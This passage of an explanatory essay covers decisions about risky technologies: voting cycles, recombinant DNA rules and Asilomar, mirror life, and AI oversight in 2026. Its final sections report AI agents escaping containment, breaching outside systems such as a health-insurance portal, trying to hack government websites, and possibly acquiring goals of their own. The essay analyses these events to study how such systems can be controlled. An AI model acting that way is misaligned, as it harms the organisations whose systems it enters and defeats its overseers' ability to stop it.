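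A planner who added up the three people's expected years of life would choose a different date, about six years from now, because the sick woman would lose so many of those years in a delay. The planner and the voters agree on every fact and use the same model, but the planner weighs how much each person stands to gain or lose, while a vote counts everyone equally.

Majority voting can also fail to settle the matter at all. Suppose that voters have to choose between launching now, launching later and never launching, and that they fall into three groups:

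| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Now | Later | Never |
| 35% | Later | Never | Now |
| 25% | Never | Now | Later |

The 40% might be mainly old or ill. The 35% would accept superintelligence once it is safer, but would rather never have it than launch it today. The 25% oppose it altogether, but fear that a delay would be even worse than an immediate launch. They might be worried about a danger Bostrom lists, that computing power keeps growing during a pause and AI then advances explosively when the pause ends. The preferences of the 25% are not single-peaked, because they like the middle option, delay, least.

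In a vote between launching now and launching later, launching now wins by 65% to 35%. Launching later beats never launching by 75% to 25%, and never launching beats launching now by 60% to 40%. Whichever option the society adopts, a majority would prefer one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

An official who arranges the votes in two rounds can choose the result, because the option left out of the first round always wins. If the first round is between "now" and "later", "now" wins it and then loses to "never". If the first round is between "later" and "never", "later" wins it and then loses to "now".

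Other voting rules avoid the cycle but produce different winners. If the option with the most first choices wins, "now" wins. If each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, "later" wins with 110 points for every 100 voters, against 105 for "now" and 85 for "never". But if officials then remove "never" from the ballot, "now" beats "later" by 65 to 35, although no voter has changed her preference between the two.

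The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem applies when a finite group of at least two voters faces at least three options and may rank them in any order. The rule has to turn their rankings into one group ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
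- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter always gets her way.

Arrow's theorem, like Turing's, sets a formal limit only on methods of a stated kind, so it does not show that democratic decisions are impossible or arbitrary. Majority voting among an odd number of people meets all the conditions if their preferences are single-peaked. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Jones and Bostrom avoid it by adding up amounts of welfare, but they must then assume that one person's extra years can make up for another's lost ones.

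A society that wants to vote on superintelligence therefore has to choose a procedure first. In the example, the supporters of each option can name a procedure under which they would win, so somebody needs the authority to choose the procedure. Voting on that choice could produce another cycle.

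## Recombinant DNA in the 1970s: rules made before the risks were known

Jones and Bostrom need a probability of disaster before they can calculate anything. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had no such estimate, but they still asked biologists worldwide to stop certain experiments.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They attach a piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new piece each time it divides. Most laboratories used *E. coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as perhaps the best-understood species in the world, humans included. But strains of *E. coli* also live in the human gut, where they can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease.

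### The halt of 1974

Berg had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked to learn that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, to have the hazards tested and to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

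They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they did not calculate that risk. They accepted that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments. Their value judgement was that losing some research for a while was better than risking an epidemic.

Berg's group had no power to enforce the halt. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed it.

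### Asilomar and its four levels

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the halt should end. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions added at this level |
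|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from most cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure kept below that outside; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
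| High | Work that could create a severely dangerous organism | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of all waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The participants put DNA from mammals in a higher level than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This was a bridging assumption, since nobody had measured the difference. The participants admitted that their estimates would be intuitive at first and planned to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

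The most original precaution was to weaken the bacteria, so that safety would not depend entirely on careful staff and good air filters. Rules soon required some strains to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the added DNA going outside the laboratory. In a spill of a billion of these bacteria, at most about ten should be able to do this.

### Who was missing from the room

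Lawyers and journalists also attended, but scientists had organised the meeting and restricted its agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists had been making public policy and "making it in private".

Decades later, Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying that time was short and that uses such as gene therapy were still remote. That is a fair reason for leaving out gene therapy, but a weaker one for leaving out weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and in the same decade the Soviet Union secretly set out to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria for use in war, a kind of work Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to stop. Even perfect rules against accidents would not have addressed this danger, because the Soviet programme was meant to cause harm.

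The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. Laboratories could partly substitute one kind for the other. Copying random fragments of monkey DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the weaker EK3 bacteria. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, who could lose their grants for breaking them. Congress debated bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

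### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings that summer, and the city council called for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city, which it later extended. The city also appointed a board of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to advise it. None of the board's members worked with recombinant DNA. Its chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the other members included a nurse and an engineer.

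The members spent more than 100 hours on the question. They visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which scientists on each side questioned the other, much like the adversary hearings Weinberg favoured. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions, such as requiring laboratories to check whether their bacteria were surviving in the guts of their staff. The council put the rules into law that February and banned P4 work from the city.

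The residents reached conclusions close to what the scientists had proposed, and the board had no better estimate of the risk than the people at Asilomar. The board wrote that the pursuit of knowledge cannot justify exposing the public to risks unless informed citizens are willing to accept them. Its report gave the council grounds to accept the risks on the city's behalf, even if the hearings arguably changed little else. The consent was still incomplete, since an escaped germ could have spread beyond the city and people in neighbouring Somerville had no say.

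### The evidence for relaxing the rules

Several findings persuaded the NIH to loosen its guidelines. Laboratories mostly used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which they had been growing since 1922. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it disappeared from their guts within days. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain interrupting stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a random piece of animal DNA would seldom make a working protein in a bacterium.

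Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at the NIH ran the most direct test. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. Berg's group had wanted to stop experiments of this kind. None of the mice that ate the bacteria became infected.

Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and exempted about a third of experiments. Further changes over the next three years lowered the requirements for most of the rest. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Companies were by then growing these bacteria in volumes far larger than ten litres. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

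He may have been right about the danger, but nobody could have known that in 1974. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats the episode as a possible existential risk and suggests that the early assessments may have been little more than a ritual, which would make the decision to resume a lucky gamble. The strongest evidence does date from after Asilomar, but the scientists resumed under restrictions and then tested specific fears instead of treating each year without a disaster as proof of safety. That evidence mainly concerned K-12 and could not show that every engineered organism is harmless.

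### Collingridge's advice

The British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people at first know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

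Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to prefer decisions they can correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix. He therefore liked technologies that are built in many small units and need little money upfront. Suppose a town can build one large power station for a billion euros or twenty small ones for 60 million each. The small ones cost 200 million more in total, but if demand for electricity stops growing after the fifth, the town has spent 300 million instead of a billion.

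The DNA rules did well by this standard. Berg's group acted before any company sold a product that depended on the technique, so the dilemma had barely begun to apply. Starting with strict rules also made the more likely mistakes easier to correct, because officials can lower a containment level by issuing a new document but might never recapture an escaped organism. However, the rules slowed research for some years.

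The approach has limits even where correction is possible. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge does not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over more powerful groups. Cambridge addressed these problems only for its own residents.

### Popper on prediction and small reforms

Collingridge owed much of his outlook to the philosopher Karl Popper, who had a more formal argument about the limits of foresight. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper reasoned as follows:

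1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's simplest reason for the second statement is that anyone who could fully predict tomorrow's discovery would already have made it today. Yampolskiy's proof about predicting a smarter agent has much the same structure. Popper also argued that no scientist or calculating machine can predict all its own future results.

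Popper's argument is compatible with some social prediction. An economist can still predict that a shortage of wheat will raise the price of bread. Similarly, Berg could predict that bacteria carrying a new resistance gene would be harder to treat, even though he could not know what biologists would discover about K-12.

Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform, in which governments make small changes, look for unwanted effects and adjust, instead of rebuilding society to a grand plan. Many people find this sensible, but it follows from the argument about prediction only if we also assume that small changes have small effects, that people will notice their mistakes in time, and that they can undo them.

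These assumptions are often, but not always, true. In 1859 a landowner in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and their descendants overran much of the continent. That small step had an enormous and irreversible effect. Sometimes a large step is safer. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in 1967, and switching lorries before other vehicles would have been dangerous.

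Popper had other reasons for favouring piecemeal reform. He thought that grand plans concentrate power and silence the people who could report problems, and that governments should put relieving suffering ahead of creating an ideal society. The first reason is a claim about politics and the second is a value judgement. Both are plausible, but neither follows from logic alone.

### When the first error is final

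Popper's and Collingridge's advice faces the same objection as Haider's adaptive management, which is that people cannot learn from a mistake that kills them all. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that trial and error therefore cannot work for existential risks.

Defenders of a step-by-step approach can reply that staged limits and early halts are meant for exactly this situation. The aim is to make survivable errors first and stop before making an unsurvivable one. Berg's group acted without waiting for an epidemic. Martin and Rowe ran an experiment that could have gone wrong, but they ran it in a sealed laboratory where the likely victims would be mice.

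This reply works only if the early stages reveal something about the later ones, and if people can recognise the last safe stage before they pass it. Feeding engineered bacteria to mice provided evidence about what might happen to people who swallowed them. A technology that caused an uncontrollable accident the first time it fully worked could not be tested this way.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biologists think mirror bacteria could be such a technology. Most of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed molecules. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.

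In December 2024 an international group of scientists asked for a halt to any attempt to create such an organism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), they wanted the halt to last until there was "compelling evidence for reassurance". Some of them had worked on creating mirror life themselves. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to projects to build mirror cells.

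As in 1974, nobody has calculated the probability of disaster. Some researchers told the public that the alarm was premature, since nobody had shown that mirror life was feasible or documented a threat from it. But the proposed halt goes further than Berg's, which his group expected to end after a meeting and some tests. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual adaptive methods offer little protection against mirror life, because they expect few reliable warning signs and think containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

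A staged approach is still possible. The United Nations University considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror organisms extremely high, so governments could forbid the organisms and let researchers continue with the molecules, which might make longer-lasting medicines. Researchers could also learn how immune cells respond to mirror molecules without making anything alive. The hard part is deciding where to stop between a useful molecule and a living cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think, even though nearly all experts agree that nobody should create it.

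Mirror life still does not exist. In November, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to create it in the next 10 to 30 years. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning do not believe anyone is actively trying to create mirror bacteria. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports a possible way to detect mirror life, which would help inspectors but would not bring back an escaped organism.

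The rules are incomplete. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and the policy generally allows researchers to design dangerous organisms on a computer. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it controls scientists mainly through their grants. Internationally, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which might lead to regulation. The strategy paper by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues recommends that the United States work with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

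### How far the case carries over to AI

Biologists in 1974 were unusually easy to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a government can restrain risky research through the grants it awards, and that scientists in a small, well-connected field can settle many disputes among themselves. The article places AI in a different group of technologies, so broad and poorly defined that rules easily target the wrong things. A rule about putting virus DNA into *E. coli* is much easier to write than a definition of superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar's bill shows.

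Training the most advanced AI systems is so expensive that only a few companies and governments can do it, and inspectors can look for the large data centres they use. AI may therefore be easier to monitor than biology. But the companies' investors expect a return, and many other businesses already depend on their products. The 1974 halt delayed some scientific papers, while a halt to AI development now could cost companies billions. AI is thus much further into the Collingridge dilemma than recombinant DNA was.

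Competition makes correction even harder. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that competitors may put all their effort into one path and stop considering others. Biologists competed mainly for discoveries, but AI companies also compete for customers, and governments fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. The Congressional Research Service warns that halting mirror-life research in one country could drive researchers abroad, and the same could happen with AI.

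The number of actors can also grow quickly. If a company publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run it, and the company cannot take it back. A few developers may build the most capable systems while thousands of people use and modify slightly older ones. Licensing only the largest developers would miss many of those people.

The biggest technical difference is what testing can show. K-12 stayed much the same for decades, so evidence about it accumulated, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and reassuring results about one model may not apply to the next. Bacteria also can't recognize a test, or look for a way around the precautions, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped containment in the summer of 2026. Staged limits could still help, for example by requiring new tests before each large increase in capability, but developers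 would have to leave enough time between stages to learn from the results.

AI companies have already received a request like Berg's. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but no leading company paused. Most of the signers were not training such systems themselves, whereas Berg's letter came from scientists who did recombinant DNA research and would have to interrupt their own work.

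## AI oversight in 2026: pledges, laws and the power to stop

By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown in their own work, as Berg's group had in 1974. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the first call on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The biologists had begun by stopping their own work, but the AI companies did not. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same first step for OpenAI. According to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, the companies' leaders thought that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone.

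### Months between an incident and its discovery

The calls followed a summer in which AI agents did things their makers had not foreseen. The best known case is the Hugging Face incident, which lasted from May to July. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. In June another OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

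OpenAI published six incident reports on 17 September, the first under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. On 25 September the company added that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no sign that they had accessed private data. The same day Transluce, an independent research laboratory, announced that it had also found agents, apparently from OpenAI, that had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the latest four as critical and took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four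 more rogue AI incidents*.

After OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

We can learn little from this about the probability of extinction, but we can learn something about unpredictability in practice. Anthropic found its cases in records it already held, and Transluce found some of OpenAI's on the open web. People had the evidence but had not looked at it or had not understood it, so Rice's theorem was not the obstacle.

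### Acting before the evidence is complete

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, three months before the Hugging Face incident began. It describes an "evidence dilemma", which is close to the Collingridge dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

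At a discussion of the report that month, Bengio singled out agents that work for long periods with passwords and internet access as a growing risk, because people have less oversight of them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Researchers had therefore foreseen this general kind of problem, if not the particular cases.

In September a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, devoted its first brief to the Hugging Face incident. The UN General Assembly had set up the panel, which has 40 independent experts and is co-chaired by Bengio. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its main warning is that halting this incident gives no assurance that humans will keep control of more capable systems.

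The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It has no power to stop an AI system. Its mandate is to inform governments without prescribing anything, so its brief lists options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of recommending one.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. They have a point about emphasis. But the panel does conclude that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and it adds the graver worry that current training methods can give agents goals of their own. Both could be true. A court can address carelessness by making the company pay damages,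 but that won't show developers how to train an agent that doesn't acquire such goals.

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

An example shows why a company might keep racing even if its leaders mean what they say. Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100 billion euros. If both race or both slow down, they split it equally. If only one races, it gets 90 billion and the other gets 10 billion. Each company that races adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

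A company that races alone can then expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 billion, and its slower rival 0.8 × 10 = 8 billion. If both race, each can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30 billion.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 8, B gets 72 |
| **A races** | A gets 72, B gets 8 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by racing, whether B slows down (72 billion against 50 billion) or races (30 billion against 8 billion). B faces the same figures, so both race and each can expect 30 billion, although each could have expected 50 billion if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

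The companies can face this dilemma even if they disagree about the danger. With these market shares, it exists whenever each racer adds more than zero and less than about 44 percentage points of risk. An executive who puts the added risk at 1 point and one who puts it at 40 would both race, though both would prefer a joint slowdown.

There are several ways out. A guaranteed penalty of more than 22 billion euros for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did. A company could also promise to slow down only if its rival does, and it would lose nothing if the rival refused. If the companies faced the same choice every year, cheating might leave a company worse off by the third year. It would gain 22 billion euros in the first year, then lose 20 billion in each later year once the other company started racing again. This assumes that the other company notices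 the cheating and that a year's lead does not decide the contest permanently. Many people in the industry doubt the second assumption.

This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify which agreement A and B should make. They could slow down and share the market equally. If A is ahead today, it might insist on 65 billion and leave B with 35 billion. B might want the reverse. Every division that gives each company more than 30 billion is better for both than racing, but none of these divisions is better for both than another, so the companies have to bargain.

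The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies. If both race, the public faces a 40% chance of disaster, and most people own no share of the 100 billion. A patient who needs a drug that faster AI might discover could still want the race to continue. Including these people means deciding how much weight to give them. Someone must also decide how long a slowdown should last and who will monitor it.

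### The dispute over antitrust law

The same table describes a price-fixing cartel if "slow down" means charging high prices and "race" means cutting them. The two companies would again be better off if they cooperated, but here their incentive to undercut each other protects their customers. A judge cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether an agreement to hold back serves safety or profit.

Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to restrict output are highly suspect. On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for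 one.

The suspicion has some precedent. In 1969 the US government accused the country's carmakers of conspiring since the 1950s to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting it. Such a joint slowdown would have harmed the public. In another case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress.

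AI companies that agreed among themselves to pause because competition is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They have legally safer options. American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, and a company that slows down because a statute requires it is not colluding. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems right. Guidance could make it clear, for example, that companies may share incident reports. A broad exemption would let them choose among the many agreements that would suit them, with no one representing the public.

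### The White House commitment

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Under it, each company is asked to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give its oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking other people's systems. An "independent external auditor" is to assess these controls, and a committee of the company's board is to review the findings.

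Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that some of the companies were already taking such steps or had promised to. The companies are to "partner" with their auditors, which suggests that each will choose and pay its own. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to monitor the effort and said he would name an overseer. He called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the signers announced no means of enforcing it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

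A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The commitment has no risk threshold, so each company decides how much danger is acceptable. Companies do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did the day before the signing, when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But that was OpenAI's own decision, and nothing in the commitment would prevent the company from reversing it the next day.

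### The binding rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. It sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their makers must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents, and test the models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour.

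The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. It left the timetable for systemic-risk models unchanged. The rules it would delay include the Act's most literal power to stop, a requirement that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

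The Act gives other people less power to stop a system. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that people on whom a high-risk system has been used have rights to information and an explanation, but that none of these rights lets them stop the system. A hospital that discovers a danger must suspend its own use and notify the maker and the authorities. It has no say in whether other hospitals keep using the system.

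The figure of 10²⁵ determines which models the strictest rules cover. The Act sets no maximum probability of disaster. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them to the Commission, which can object. The code requires companies to consider loss of control, among other dangers.

California's law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

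Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, but it does not set the probability of catastrophe at which a company must stop. Most of its categories of reportable incident also involve injury or death. Another category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, but it exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face incident qualifies.

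| | Who sets the acceptable risk | Main evidence | Who outside the company can order a stop | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment | Each company | Company controls, with an external audit | Nobody | None announced |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The company proposes, the Commission can object | Company tests, incident reports, the Commission's own evaluations | The Commission, for models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
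| Senate Bill 53 | Each large developer, in a published framework | Company assessments, incident reports, whistleblowers | No official under this law | $1 million per violation |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of 30 billion euros is 900 million euros. That is far more than California can demand, but a small fraction of the 22 billion that would end the race in the invented example. The threat to take a model off the European market probably matters more than the fine. But none of the Commission's listed powers clearly covers a training run in California, and the Hugging Face incident happened during training and testing.

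Courts may fill part of the gap. Plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A large enough award would work like the penalty in the table, but judges usually act only after the damage is done. Congress remains deadlocked on a federal law, and Trump opposes one.

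### What it means to be in control

Someone may have the legal power to stop an AI system and still be unable to use that power in time. This is the main concern of *Who Can Say No?*, by three Swedish authors and Martin McKee, a professor of public health in London. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision. The person must also have something to lose by failing to act. When a decision can't be reversed, control exists only if somebody can prevent it.

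They distinguish this from technical control, which is whether engineers can stop a system at all. Stopping a system takes both a working off switch and someone with the authority to press it. The monitors and checkpoints described earlier could provide the switch.

The paper puts three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
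- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has tested one.

By this standard the 2026 arrangements are incomplete. Detection failed for about two months in the Hugging Face incident. The White House commitment includes outside checks, but the auditor can't overrule the company. Amodei's embedded evaluators can look at more than most auditors, but they can't stop anything either. He compared them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because the bank can't stop the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can follow known steps from asking a question to issuing an order, and someone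 at the top has the power to act.

They want the same for AI. All the laboratories would pay into a fund that finances the supervisors. A supervisor could block a training run above a certain size, the release of a model above a certain capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. The companies would first accept this by contract, and the stops would take effect only when enough of them had signed. This is the conditional promise that makes cooperation safe in the two-company example. A law would come later, since a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract.

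For the third question, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review planned in advance. It would also commit to what must be finished before the next big step. The authors say these numbers can't replace judgement. A review's length doesn't show how good it is, so comparing the two times can only give a warning sign. They add that fixed rules only shift discretion to the people who define and measure what triggers them.

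Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them some interest in the measures they propose. They also admit that no theory they cite shows that these measures would work. The definition of control is useful even to someone who rejects the measures, because it turns a vague promise of oversight into things outsiders can check.

### Are institutions too slow or too captured?

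Sceptics doubt that any of this could decide the outcome, partly because political institutions move more slowly than AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He writes that in four years AI went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026.

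The other complaint is capture, meaning that the industry controls the people who should control it. The companies that signed the White House commitment are also responsible for carrying it out. One signer, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, and had argued two weeks earlier that developers should "run as fast as you can". The Information estimated that Anthropic alone had agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in 11 months. Even formal powers may go unused. The Swiss banking regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad authority over it, but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

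The objection that institutions are too slow to oversee AI is weaker than it looks, because an institution doesn't have to keep up with a technology that must wait for its approval. New drugs already wait for the FDA. Stock exchanges decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so nobody needs to deliberate during a crash. Legislators would have to act once, to require approval before a company takes the next step. After that, delay would hold back the company instead of the regulator. The drawback is that useful systems would have to wait too.

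The risk of capture is harder to answer. Independent pay, public records and a right of appeal reduce it, but a supervisor will always depend on the laboratory for access, and often for expertise, since the people who understand these systems have usually worked for the companies or hope to. The best reply is that the alternatives have the same problem, and the public can at least question and replace an imperfect supervisor. If a government used a formula instead, the industry would lobby over the numbers that go into it. If institutions do nothing, the decision falls to company executives, who have the most to gain from going ahead.

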